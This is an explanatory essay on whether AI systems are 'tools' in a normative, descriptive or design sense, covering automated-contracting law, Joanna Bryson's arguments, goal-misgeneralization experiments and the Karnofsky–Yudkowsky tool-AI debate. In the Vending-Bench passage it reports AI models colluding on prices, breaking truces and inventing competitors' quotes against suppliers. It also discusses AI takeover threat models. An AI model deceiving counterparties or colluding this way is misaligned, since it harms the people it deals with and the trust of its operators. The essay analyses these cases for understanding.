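# Normative and descriptive senses of calling AI systems tools

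## What "AI is a tool" can mean

Lawyers, philosophers, engineers and company executives all say that "AI is a tool", but they do not all mean the same thing. Some make the normative claim that law and morality ought to treat an AI system as a tool, which people own and answer for. Others make the descriptive claim that an AI system behaves as a tool, or will do so, and pursues no goals of its own. Many speakers intend both. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, openly offers its thesis as a description, a prediction and a prescription. The two claims nevertheless need different evidence, and either can be true while the other is false.

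These claims often come with a design claim, which is that engineers ought to build AI systems so that the descriptive claim is true. The design claim is also normative, but it concerns engineering and leaves open how courts and owners should treat the resulting systems. It would be pointless if AI systems could only ever be tools, so the people who make it tend to doubt the descriptive claim.

For example, a small grocery might use a program to order its stock. One version of the program follows fixed rules, such as ordering forty cartons of milk from the usual dairy when fewer than ten remain. Another version has the goal of keeping the shelves full at the lowest cost, but no fixed rules for meeting it. One week it orders four hundred cases of coffee to reach a volume discount and offers the surplus to the café next door, which nobody at the shop had foreseen.

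Some programs are target-seeking. In 2025, for example, the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office. The instructions, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, gave it a target ("Your task is to generate profits from it") and a few limits on order size and debt, but no list of what to buy. Anthropic reports that the model found two suppliers of Dutch products when staff asked for a brand of chocolate milk, and that one employee's joking request for a tungsten cube led to a series of orders for specialty metals.

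### What would count as evidence

The evidence for the descriptive claim is mostly behavioural. Behaviour is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to assume that the system steers towards some outcome, including when circumstances change. We can therefore test for goal-directedness by changing the circumstances. If the dairy closes, the fixed-rule program keeps sending it orders, while the target-seeking program finds another dairy.

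Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, apply much the same test to a robot vacuum cleaner. Its movements make most sense as using information and energy to do a job, whereas a speck of dust in a draught might trace the same path without any purpose. Chai and Railton list seven capacities that come in degrees, rather than drawing one line between agents and everything else. The capacities are representing the environment, goal-directedness, attaching expected values to possible actions, deciding, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch barely has these capacities, while current AI agents, meaning systems that choose and carry out a series of actions towards an objective with little human direction, have them to a much greater degree.

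The phrase "of its own" in the descriptive claim is ambiguous. Chai and Railton note that, for now, the humans who operate AI agents mostly set the end goals, and the systems have freedom only over sub-goals and plans. The shop gave its program the goal of full shelves at low cost, but nobody gave it the goal of supplying coffee to the neighbours. If only end goals count, both versions of the program are tools. It seems more useful to count sub-goals as well, and to call a goal the system's own whenever no person gave it, because the surprises come from the sub-goals. Much of the disagreement over whether today's systems are "just tools" is probably about which goals count as a system's own.

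Tests with simulated businesses provide decent evidence that AI models can behave in goal-directed ways and form their own sub-goals. In Vending-Bench, a benchmark from the testing company Andon Labs, a model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* says that the score in the current version is the money left at the end. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that three models running competing machines began to coordinate prices by email, and that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, another of the models, Claude Opus 5, invented competitors' quotes to use against suppliers and broke eleven price truces. Nobody would predict invented quotes from a list of ordering rules,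 but they are unsurprising if we assume that the model steers towards a larger balance. The testers set the end goal, however, and the results are not evidence that the models had some further aim that nobody gave them.

None of this bears directly on the normative claim, which depends on who could most easily have prevented a bad order, who has the money to cover it, who profits when the program does well, and whether owning the system wrongs anybody (which it might, if the system had a well-being to harm). A statute that treats software as a tool is evidence of what legislators decided, but it doesn't show that their decision was right.

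The design claim needs both sorts of support. Its defenders must show that systems with goals of their own cause harm that tools would not, and that engineers can build useful systems without such goals. For example, the fixed-rule program would never have bought the coffee, but it also would not have found a new dairy.

### The shop in all four combinations

In 2024 the United Nations' trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which states can enact as their own law. It covers both systems that always give the same output for the same input and systems that do not. Its central rule legally attributes a system's action to the person or company that uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected outcome does not by itself change this. An optional article adds an exception. If a shop's system places an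 order that the shop could not reasonably have expected, the supplier cannot rely on the order if it knew or should have known that the shop did not expect it. Otherwise the supplier can hold the shop to the order, whichever kind of system placed it.

If the law ought to work that way, the normative claim is true of both programs; otherwise, it could be false of either.

| | Descriptive claim true: the program follows fixed rules | Descriptive claim false: the program finds its own ways to the target |
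|---|---|---|
| **Normative claim true** | The shop owns the program and pays for the milk. | The shop owns the program and pays for the coffee as well. |
| **Normative claim false** | The law ought to give the program a fund and let suppliers sue it, although it only follows rules. | The program ought to hold rights and debts in its own name, and owes for the coffee itself. |

The top right-hand box describes the ordinary legal position of a dog, although it may look unstable. Dalton Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, examines the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the US law on acting for others. The Restatement classes animals with inanimate objects, as instruments of the people who use them. The material in its notes does the same, while accepting that animals have purposes, desires and aversions. If a dog takes a sausage from a butcher,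 its owner has to pay for it, even though the dog acted on its own desire.

The bottom left-hand box looks stranger, since it contains things that behave exactly like tools but are not treated as tools. But a legal person is only something that can hold rights and duties in its own name. Legislators have given that status to companies and, in New Zealand in 2017, to the Whanganui River, without anyone having to prove that the river steers towards anything. A legislature might decide that suppliers would be safer if each ordering program, however simple, had its own fund. That could well be a bad idea, but not because the program is simple.

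### Four things called "agent"

People who deny that AI is a tool often say that it is an agent, which only moves the ambiguity to another word.

The target-seeking program is an AI agent in the engineers' sense, but it can still be a tool in their sense. The phrase "AI agent" comes from computer science, and Desai and Riedl (2026) point out in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that computer scientists regard agents as instruments that add to human capacity, which makes agents a kind of tool in that field.

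In law, an agent is someone authorised to act for another, the principal, and able to change the principal's legal position by doing so. A human buyer employed by the shop is an agent in this sense, but the program is not. Powell reports that the Restatement requires both principal and agent to be persons and "at present" excludes computer programs. A human buyer owes the shop loyalty, whereas the program has no duties to it. When a human buyer exceeds the shop's instructions and the seller knows it, the shop can normally refuse the goods. But if a state adopts UNCITRAL's basic rule without the optional article, and has no similar protection elsewhere in its law, the shop could be bound by a purchase made through a tool that it could have refused if an agent had made it.

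A moral agent is something that others hold responsible for its actions, as they would a clerk who ordered four hundred cases of coffee out of spite. A moral patient is something whose well-being places obligations on others, whether or not it is responsible for anything. A baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent. In the loosest sense, an agent is anything that has effects, which includes both versions of the program as well as a "cleaning agent" such as bleach.

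Desai and Riedl wrote partly in answer to a call to take the word "agent" seriously in its legal and social sense. They think the shared word obscures more than it clarifies, and they warn that companies' talk of "agentic" AI can mislead people into seeing conscious intent in software. The warning is fair, but it does not support the descriptive claim that AI systems are tools, because behaviour can be goal-directed without conscious intent, as a robot vacuum cleaner's is.

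The education researcher Jon Dron observes in *Just a metatool* that people call a dish sponge, but not a dishwasher, a tool, because the machine manages the washing itself. In this everyday sense of "tool", Dron denies that generative AI is one, but he holds that it acts on its users' intentions and not on its own. So a person can reject the sentence "AI is a tool" and still accept the descriptive claim.

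### From "is" to "ought", and back

David Hume gave the classic statement of the gap between the two kinds of claim in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He observes that writers on morality describe God or human affairs for some time, then switch from "is" to "ought" without notice. The "ought" expresses a new relation, and Hume asks how it "can be a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it". A few paragraphs earlier, he gives the example of an oak that drops a seed, which grows into a sapling that overtops and kills the parent tree. The relations of cause and effect are the same as when a person murders a parent, but nobody blames the sapling. Similarly, a complete description of the shop's coffee order, including all the code, contains no statement about who should pay.

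A well-known reply comes from the philosopher John Searle, who argued in 1964 that some facts do yield obligations. On his account, the fact that someone made a promise implies that they ought to keep it. "The shop ordered the coffee, so the shop ought to pay" appears to work the same way. But the conclusion follows so directly only because the inference relies on the institution of contract, and the dispute is about whether that institution should count a program's order as the shop's order.

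Facts can still be relevant to morality and law on Hume's view, but he asks for a reason when someone infers a moral claim from them. In arguments about AI, that reason is a bridging premise, an extra assumption needed to infer a normative claim from a descriptive one, or the reverse. Three inferences are common, and each needs a different premise.

*People treat it as a tool, so it will behave as one.* This argument infers a fact from how people treat the program, the reverse of the inference Hume complained of. It needs the causal premise that treatment shapes behaviour, which has some merit. A shop that must pay for every odd order has reason to cap the program's spending or go back to the fixed-rule version. But this pressure acts on the shop, not the program. One objection in the paper *AI Agents are not ready* to treating AI agents as legal agents is that liability cannot deter them.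 The premise therefore holds only as far as the shop can tell beforehand which program will keep behaving as a tool, and it could not tell this in the coffee case.

*It does not behave as a tool, so the law should not treat it as one.* This inference depends on the premise that nothing with goals of its own may be a mere instrument in law. Powell states such a premise outright, arguing that personhood depends on the moral recognition of autonomy, so autonomous systems should count as persons. But a dog also has goals of its own, so anyone who accepts the premise must either extend it to animals or explain what kind of autonomy the program has and the dog lacks.

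The argument "it behaves as a tool, so the law should treat it as one" sounds so natural that people tend not to state its premise, that whatever lacks goals of its own should be somebody's property and responsibility. UNCITRAL's guide to the model law calls automated systems "tools with no independent will or legal personality". The lack of independent will belongs to the descriptive claim and the lack of legal personality to the normative one, and it is unclear from the phrase whether the second is supposed to follow from the first. The rule itself does not need that inference. The guide recognises that AI systems can pursue predefined objectives as well as perform predefined actions, which is the difference between the shop's two programs, and the law covers both. For unexpected orders, the guide starts from a different principle, that a business using such a system in its trade bears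 the risk of what it produces. That principle rests on fairness and risk, so it would still hold if the program turned out to have goals of its own.

The Restatement's notes rely more heavily on the inference. According to Powell, they cite an article arguing that a programmed machine cannot be a legal agent, partly because it lacks volition and merely follows its programming. Dogs have volition and are classified the same way, so lack of volition cannot determine the classification.

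### Gunkel's grid

The philosopher David Gunkel made a similarly structured analysis in the 2018 article "The Other Question" and the book *Robot Rights*, published the same year. Drawing on Hume, Gunkel separated the question of whether robots *can* have rights from whether they *should*, and sorted the literature into the four possible pairs of answers. Some writers hold that robots cannot have rights and therefore should not. Others hold that robots can, or one day will be able to, and therefore should. Both positions infer the second answer from the first, so they need a bridging premise.

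The other two positions do not infer whether robots should have rights from whether they can. Gunkel places Joanna Bryson's argument that robots should be owned and used as tools under "can, but should not". He places the legal scholar Kate Darling under "cannot, but should". Darling has proposed legal protection for social robots because people grow attached to them and because cruelty to a lifelike machine may lead people to treat living things worse. Gunkel found none of the four positions satisfactory. Following the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, he looked for moral standing in how people encounter and respond to a robot, before they assess its properties.

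The grid does not exactly match the two claims about tools. Gunkel's "can" concerns whatever a holder of rights must have, such as consciousness or the capacity to suffer, and a purchasing program could be thoroughly goal-directed and have neither. "No rights" is only part of the normative claim, which also requires that some person answer for what the machine does.

### Where the claims touch

Someone can have a duty only if they are able to fulfil it. Philosophers call this principle "ought implies can" and usually trace it to Immanuel Kant. It means that facts about a system matter, within limits, to how the law should treat it. *AI Agents are not ready* makes this sort of argument about US law, under which a legal agent owes the principal loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. It argues that AI agents cannot fulfil these duties because of fundamental features of how they work. If that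 is right, the shop cannot replace its human buyer with a program and expect to be owed the same loyalty.

The argument rules out one alternative to treating the program as a tool. It does not show that the shop must bear the loss, which could also fall on the supplier or the program's developer. The inability that the argument relies on can also be temporary. Desai and Riedl want engineers to include the duty of loyalty in the training that aligns AI systems with human values. If this worked, it would change the facts the argument relies on. The law can supply some abilities by itself. For example, a program has no money to pay damages, but a statute could give it a fund.

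The same principle applies to the shop. The normative claim puts a duty on it, which presupposes that it can do something about the orders. It need not foresee each one, and UNCITRAL's guide says explicitly that attribution does not require awareness of the individual operations. But the shop should be able to set a spending limit, take out insurance or switch the program off. The harder the program is to predict and stop, the less effective those measures are, and the weaker the case for holding the shop alone responsible. This argument connects the descriptive claim to the normative one without relying on any view of what the program deserves. A defender of the shop's liability can reply that the law commonly holds the keeper of a tiger liable however careful the keeper was, because nobody has to keep a tiger. On that view, the shop can be held liable because it could have chosen the fixed-rule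 program instead.

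## Joanna Bryson's argument that robots should be owned and used as tools

Joanna Bryson is a computer scientist and, since 2020, Professor of Ethics and Technology at the Hertie School in Berlin. In the mid-1990s she worked on a humanoid robot at MIT that did not work at all. Colleagues who had seen or only heard of it told her, unprompted, that unplugging it would be unethical. She thought they were confused about what a robot is, and she has defended versions of the normative claim ever since.

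Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, argued that people should build, sell and legally treat robots as slaves, not as companions of equal standing. She used "robot" for any artificial thing that turns perception into action in the real world, including a digital assistant that only talks, so the argument covers today's AI agents. By "slave" she meant an owned servant, not an owned person. She made four claims, of which only the second is descriptive: (1) it is good to have servants if this degrades nobody, (2) something that is not a person, such as a robot, can do a servant's work, (3) owning robots is proper and normal, and (4) nobody should let owners mistake their machines for persons.

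The word "slave" caused trouble, and Bryson explained her choice in a later blog post. She had assumed that everyone rejects human slavery, so she expected the word to stress that robots are not human. She came to think that nobody can use it without invoking its human history, and she dropped the line from her talks. But she also wrote that it would be wrong to own the artificial workers in the play *R.U.R.* and the film *Blade Runner*, because they are in effect modified clones. She argued that since people will own whatever they manufacture, they should not manufacture anything that it would be wrong to own.

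### The harms she expects

Some of the harms Bryson described fall on individuals. People have limited time and attention for relationships, and she feared that they would spend it on machines that gain nothing from it. She allowed for exceptions, because isolated old people are healthier with a dog and might also be healthier with a robot. Her evidence for this harm was thin. She cited research on the decline of social ties in the twentieth century and suggested that radio, television and computer games had absorbed people's drive to socialise, but she offered this only as a likely explanation.

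Bryson also worried that organisations would use machines to escape blame. At the time, researchers were proposing battlefield robots that would make ethical decisions. She compared blaming such a robot to blaming American privates for the abuse of detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, when ultimate responsibility lay with the chain of command. She wrote that when an ordinary tool causes damage, the operator is normally at fault, or the manufacturer if the tool was badly made, and she wanted the same rule for robots.

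She also described an unstaffed railway station where a train failed to make its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning, and nobody was there to apologise or arrange a taxi to the airport. Responsibility disappeared because the railway company had removed the staff, not because anyone mistook a machine for a person. The example therefore supports her view that people must answer for what machines do, but gives much less support to her fourth claim, about what people believe robots to be.

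In her more recent work, Bryson blames the organisation more directly. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, use the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which responsibility is lost once an AI system is involved. They argue that such arrangements result from decisions about the design of the technology and the institution. For example, officials who believe that AI is unavoidably opaque may buy a system that keeps no proper records, and so end up with an opaque system.

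### The accurate metaphor and the appropriate one

Bryson recognized the difference between the descriptive and normative claims about tools. Early in the 2010 chapter, she asks what the "correct" metaphor for a robot is and explains that "correct" can mean accurate ("what are we really producing?") or appropriate, which concerns what people should try to build and how they should sell it. *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (Evans, Robbins and Bryson, 2025) applies much the same pair of tests to "collaboration" with AI, assessing whether the term is accurate and whether it is desirable.

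In the chapter, however, she alternates between the two meanings, and it is not always clear which one she intends. Her statement that robots are tools sounds descriptive, but she adds that she means in the domain of ethics. She also calls a digital assistant "an agent, an actor, living in and changing the world", and says that an autonomous robot by definition has its own motivational structure. These statements are compatible with calling robots tools, since something that has motives, such as a dog, can still be owned by people.

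She has kept to this position. In the slides for a 2026 keynote, *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, Bryson (2026) uses "agent" in the loosest sense, for any vector of change, including chemical agents. The slides also describe the language models behind chatbots as "by no means autonomous". In the abstract for the talk, Bryson is horrified that ordinary users give control of their passwords and credit cards to systems that nobody has validated, which suggests she does not see these systems as inert. Schmitz and Bryson call the choice between "tool" and "moral subject" a false dichotomy. In their view, an AI system in a government office can be an active entity with no moral status, much like the office's own procedures.

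Bryson says robots have goals, but not goals *of their own* in the sense that matters for the descriptive claim, because all of their goals come from people.

### Moral status as a choice

The 2010 chapter uses "moral agency" loosely, to describe something people would have obligations to. Her later work separates moral agents from moral patients. *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2016; revised for journal publication in 2018) argues that nobody can discover whether AI deserves either status, because societies construct both their ethical systems and AI. They therefore face two linked decisions: what status to give a machine and what kind of machine to build. Human cultures already treat some books and flags as moral patients and could do the same for robots, but Bryson asks whether they should.

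Bryson's two criteria are that a moral system should be coherent and that new norms should disturb existing ones as little as possible. She then considers who would benefit from AI to which humans owe duties. Humans would mostly flatter themselves by creating it, although she concedes that moral status might one day be a simpler way to control very complex machines. A drawback is that manufacturers and politicians could blame the machines. The machines would not benefit, because engineers can leave out the longing for status and the fear of injury that would make servitude bad for them. She concludes that people are obliged not to build AI to which they would owe duties.

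Bryson's argument is consistent with Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", since she draws its conclusion from openly normative criteria. She even writes that "Is is not ought". But she also accepts that "ought" requires "able", and builders can follow her advice only if they are able to decide what their machines will want. Whether they can is an engineering question, and its answer does not depend on how robots ought to be treated or whether the law gives them rights.

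Her recent statements rely more on factual claims. In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, a reply to a correspondent, Bryson (2026) calls the 2010 chapter early work and says that it is impossible to build an artefact that is a human's peer. She concludes that making any artefact a legal person would "therefore" break justice and democracy. That inference also requires the premise that only peers should be legal persons, which anyone who accepts the legal personality of rivers or companies will reject.

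### Do builders determine a robot's goals?

Both texts depend on a descriptive premise that Bryson stated in the 2010 chapter. "We determine their goals and behaviour", she wrote, either directly, or indirectly by specifying the robot's intelligence, or even more indirectly by specifying how it acquires that intelligence. She added that however indirect this influence is, it starts with a human decision to create the robot.

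"Determine" here could mean that builders *choose* the goals, or only that they *cause* them. Someone who leaves a pan of oil on a hot stove causes a kitchen fire without choosing one. The difference hardly mattered for the robots that Bryson built as a researcher. Her keynote slides summarise her design method as one in which structured plans supply the robot's priorities, so an engineer can read the priorities in the plan.

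It matters a great deal for systems that learn. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to get more reward. The builders choose the reward but do not write the goal into the program, and several different goals may earn the same reward during training.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; final version 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the problem. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. A computer generates the levels, so the program cannot memorise a route. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places.

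The trained program still jumped over the obstacles and avoided the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned exactly the same reward in training, and the program had learned to go right.

Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for when a system scores badly in new circumstances because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward from the intended one. To define this formally, they average the probability of the system's path over agents with different possible goals, weighting each goal by how plausible it was beforehand. They then do the same for "devices", which are programs that do not optimise anything. The goal has misgeneralised if the reward is low and the path is more probable on average for the agents than for the devices. They could calculate this only in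 a tiny grid world, where a program that walked reliably to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, while one that had memorised a route and got stuck had a probability of 0.07.

### How much CoinRun proves

A sceptic could say that "go right" is hardly a goal, since the trained program seems to have a preferred direction more than a destination. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, a baseline program that cycled through three rightward moves got the coin 55.5% of the time when the coin could be anywhere, and the trained program did less than four percentage points better. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the trained program's internal state does not represent the coin at all. Langosco and colleagues also tried a version in which the character could pass through the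 end wall. The character reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going.

The sceptic has a point, and CoinRun is poor evidence that machines develop rich purposes of their own. But it is strong evidence against the claim that builders choose what a trained system pursues, because the builders in this case had specified the reward perfectly and the code worked.

Some of the experimental results also favor Bryson's position. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, most of the problem went away. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the program to find them anywhere. Builders can therefore often correct their program, but only if they know what it has confused. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026)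 contains a general proof that training may produce the wrong goal whenever the training environment does not distinguish it from the right one. In a complicated environment, nobody can list all the pairs of goals that coincide.

Bryson anticipated a version of this objection. In 2016 she wrote that people could reasonably say that a machine acts "of its own volition" only if its makers had obscured its workings so much that nobody could predict it by other means. She did not think that neural networks or reinforcement learning met this condition, because engineers understand the basic principles of optimisation. CoinRun shows the weakness of that reply. Everyone involved understood that training would favour whatever earned reward, but nobody could tell from this principle which of two equally rewarded goals the program would learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which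 retells the coin experiment, concludes that developers of today's general-purpose models cannot fully predict or control how a model will behave.

### Goals left over from earlier training

CoinRun programs go through one round of training, whereas companies train the leading AI models in several stages with different objectives, some of which are meant to shape the model's values. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what happens to earlier goals in such a sequence. They trained 108 programs to reach objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes. Twelve learned one target, and the other 96 learned two in succession. Brown and Young then gave each program a choice between two objects, often ones it had never seen, using 100 mazes for each of 276 pairings.

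The programs' choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted which of two objects a program would choose more often in about 90% of the pairings held back for testing. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second target lacked. If the two targets shared a feature, such as being red, the program's preference for that feature grew stronger, and it learned less about the new feature.

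This makes it harder to tell who Bryson means by "we". A company that adapts another company's model may be building on goals that it neither set nor knows about, and it would be misleading to say that either company, or the two together, chose the result.

But Brown and Young also found a good deal of order. They built a simple mathematical model of how preferences change during training, with 57 adjustable numbers shared across 298 programs, each with 4.8 million parameters. When fitted only to programs with one round of training, the model predicted the preferences of programs with two. If methods like this worked for large models, builders could come much closer to choosing goals rather than just causing them. So far, the evidence comes from one type of network and one training algorithm in small mazes, and the predictions were imperfect even there.

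### Her case against fearing a takeover

Since 1996 Bryson has also maintained a web page on AI and society. She wrote it partly because some researchers were telling reporters that intelligent machines would take over the world, and her first aim is to explain why this will not happen. Her argument starts from the claim that machines are not people, or even apes.

| Reason on the web page | Kind of claim | Does it need builders to choose the goals? |
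|---|---|---|
| The cleverest thing does not automatically win: calculators beat people at arithmetic and take over nothing. | Forecast | Yes |
| AI raises the same ethical problems as other artefacts. | Normative | No |
| Nobody should exploit people's ignorance to make them think that AI is human. | Normative | No |
| People write robots as they write novels, so they can pick the goals, and they will own the result. | Descriptive, with a normative conclusion about ownership | Yes |
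| Fear of a future takeover distracts from what AI and human culture are doing now. | Normative, about priorities | No |

The normative reasons for treating robots as tools may all be right, but they are no reason to worry less about an AI takeover. Just as the wrongness of selling tigers as house cats doesn't affect whether tigers bite, these reasons don't affect how AI systems will behave.

The calculator comparison is a fair reply to forecasts that intelligence alone will lead to domination. It is a weaker reply to worries about capable systems with the wrong goals, because a calculator has no goals. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson says that any self-learning machine "would rapidly evolve preferences that suit its machine nature, not ours", and that it might end up about as similar to us as crabgrass. She meant this as a reason not to hand the future over to machines, but it contradicts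 the idea that all of a robot's goals come from its builders. The fact that machines are not people also does little to answer these worries, since crabgrass can take over a lawn without being a person.

The web page also contains a counterexample to its comparison with novels. Bryson describes human culture as a kind of superintelligent machine that is replacing large wild animals with people, cows and a few other species, although nobody specifically intended this. If millions of deliberate human decisions can produce an outcome nobody chose, the fact that people make every robot is a weak guarantee.

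None of this makes a takeover likely. A program that runs past a coin is harmless, and good monitoring or strict limits on what a system can access could provide other reasons for confidence. Bryson predicts that people will seize power by pretending that robots are responsible for what those people decide. She could well be right, but that would not rule out a takeover by the robots themselves.

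### If the premise fails

Bryson replies that people remain responsible however a robot's goals arose. In 2016 she wrote that unexpected effects in a complex system do not reduce the designers' duty to watch for and account for them, and that courts take the same view. If someone's dog or car kills a child, the owner is not charged with murder but can be guilty of negligence or manslaughter for losing control of it. She asks why a robot should be different.

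The reply is strong because a dog has goals that its owner did not choose. It needs only the weaker meaning of "determine", that people cause the robot to exist and could have decided otherwise. Bryson also argues for human responsibility without mentioning goals. Schmitz and Bryson point out that legal accountability works only on those who reliably respond to penalties, as humans do because they value their time, rank and freedom. A machine that chose all its goals itself could still be indifferent to prison.

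So the core of Bryson's normative claim still holds. People can still own robots and answer for them, and the harms of wasted attention and misplaced blame are just as bad if a robot's goals surprised its makers. But the reply does not settle which people should answer for the robot. Under her 2010 rule, the operator is to blame, or the manufacturer if the product was badly made. When a system with the right reward and working code learns the wrong goal, the operator may have done nothing unusual, and it is debatable whether the manufacturer made the product badly.

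Other parts of her case are weaker. In 2010 she suggested that a robot could count as an extension of its owner's mind, but only if all its goals came from the owner. The forecast that machines will not take over loses its main support.

Bryson says that people can remain agnostic about whether machines have experiences, because engineers can simply avoid building motivations that involve suffering, and that no existing system suffers. The maze and coin experiments didn't involve suffering, but if training can produce motivations that nobody chose, engineers can't be sure they have left out the ones that involve suffering. The duty not to build AI to which people would have obligations would then become much more demanding. It might rule out training any system whose motivations its builders cannot check, including many that companies already sell as tools.

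## The 2012 exchange between Holden Karnofsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky on tool AI

Bryson's case against fearing a takeover relies on builders choosing what their machines pursue. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave a different reason not to fear one. He thought the most capable AI would probably pursue nothing, because it would only give advice. He was explaining his doubts about the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute wanted to build "Friendly AI", meaning a machine more intelligent than people, with goals that would be good for them. Karnofsky complained that the institute assumed such a machine would be an agent and had never explained why it could not be a tool. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, replied the same year.

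In this exchange, Karnofsky uses "tool" for a program that works out what to do and then shows somebody the answer, whereas Bryson uses the word for something that people own and answer for. Karnofsky's sense doesn't depend on ownership or rights. The grocery's ordering program is a tool in his sense if it only prints a recommended order, even if a statute has given it legal rights, and it is an agent if it also places the order, even if the shop owns it.

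### Google Maps as the model

Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps. It scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings, print the route or ignore it. Karnofsky argued that Google Maps has no reason to trick the driver, because it isn't trying to maximise anything.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as two sets of instructions with the same first step, which is to calculate the action that would do most to raise some quantity, given the available data. A tool then displays that action, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries it out. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can always choose to display the result, and he believed this separation was possible in most or all modern software. IBM's Watson, for example, buzzed in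 and answered on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its top answers with a score for each.

This definition treats two separate conditions as one: the program only displays things, and it has no goal that the display serves. The grocery's fixed-rule program has no goals, but it fails the display condition because it sends its orders straight to the dairy. Another program might display text and do nothing else, yet choose the text that would steer its readers towards some outcome. Only the condition about goals matches the descriptive claim that AI is a tool.

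### The pseudocode, with numbers

Karnofsky had already sketched his machine as a short program in an email exchange that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who co-founded Skype, shared the institute's worries. Simplified and applied to driving, the program looks like this:

```
rule = work_out_what_the_user_wants(request)
for each route in the list:
    outcome = predict(route, data)
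    score = rule(outcome)
    if score is higher than best_score:
        best_score = score
        best_route = route
display(best_route)
```

Suppose a driver wants to get to the airport quickly but dislikes tolls. The first line turns this request into a scoring rule, such as 100 points, minus one for every minute and two for every euro in tolls. The loop then scores each route in turn and stores the best so far.

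| Route | Predicted time | Toll | Score | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 30 minutes | €8 | 100 − 30 − 16 = 54 | Motorway |
| Ring road | 38 minutes | none | 100 − 38 = 62 | Ring road |
| Town centre | 45 minutes | none | 100 − 45 = 55 | Ring road |

The program displays the ring road. If the driver adds that her employer pays the tolls, the motorway scores highest, at 70, and the program displays that instead. A programmer with access to a self-driving car could make this tool into an agent just by replacing "display" with "drive" in the last line.

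Karnofsky imagined the same code answering any question, such as how to cure a disease. He thought only the "predict" function would have to go beyond what people and computers could already do. It would work like human judgement, but on better hardware and with more data. He saw no danger in this function, since people can think through the consequences of an action without performing it.

Tallinn replied that the prediction function was the part that worried him. It had to be as good as human intelligence at everything, so he called it "a rug" with all the potential problems swept under it. He asked what would stop such a machine from causing harmful side effects while it worked on a really hard question. Karnofsky thought that a formula applied to fixed data could not interfere with the world. Their disagreement depends on whether prediction at that level can be such a formula, which can't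 be determined from the code because the function is left blank.

### Possible, expected and safer

Karnofsky claimed that artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can handle roughly the whole range of intellectual tasks) could work as a tool of this kind, that people should expect it to, and that such a tool would be far safer than an agent.

The claims about possibility and expectation are descriptive. When Karnofsky wrote that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work", he meant "ought" as in "the train ought to be here by six". He was saying what to expect, not what people should build. His main evidence was that practically all software already worked as a tool. He also thought that people let a program carry out actions only once they are very confident that it is safe. He told Tallinn that connecting Google Maps to a car's controls was "neither easy nor tempting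 to any reasonable person".

Karnofsky's claim about safety is also factual, but it supports a design claim. If tools are much safer than agents and nearly as useful, engineers have a good reason to build tools. He did tell Tallinn that a greedy owner could use a tool to develop superweapons and take control of the world, but he denied that the machine would do this by itself.

Another problem for the design claim is that some people might build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky considered this and replied that anyone reckless enough to do so would also ignore theories of Friendly AI, so the remedy was security measures to stop them. The reply is fair as a criticism of the institute, but it weakens his forecast that programmers will build tools by default, without being urged to. That default isn't very reliable if somebody has to stop them from building agents.

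### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky accepted that a tool might turn out to be the best design. He objected that "just make suggestions" sounds safe in English, but safety depends on the mathematics inside the program. He went through the code to show how much of that mathematics was missing.

The loop over all possible actions is unrealistic. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route, but uses computational shortcuts to find a good one that may not be the best. General questions have vastly more possible answers, so the answer a program returns depends on how it searches as well as on what the user wants. Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to show what a good search can require. By his account, it took fifteen years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another fifteen to find an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. People managed this by studying the structure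 of the puzzle and inventing new methods. A machine that outdoes them would have to do original research and write its own programs, rather than just score the items on a list.

The last line also has a problem. The chess computer Deep Blue bases its recommended move on a tree of billions of move sequences, which is too large for a chess player to follow. If a machine proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can check the proposal by reading it. Requiring plans that users can understand would mean that the program has to model its readers and choose what to tell them according to how they will react.

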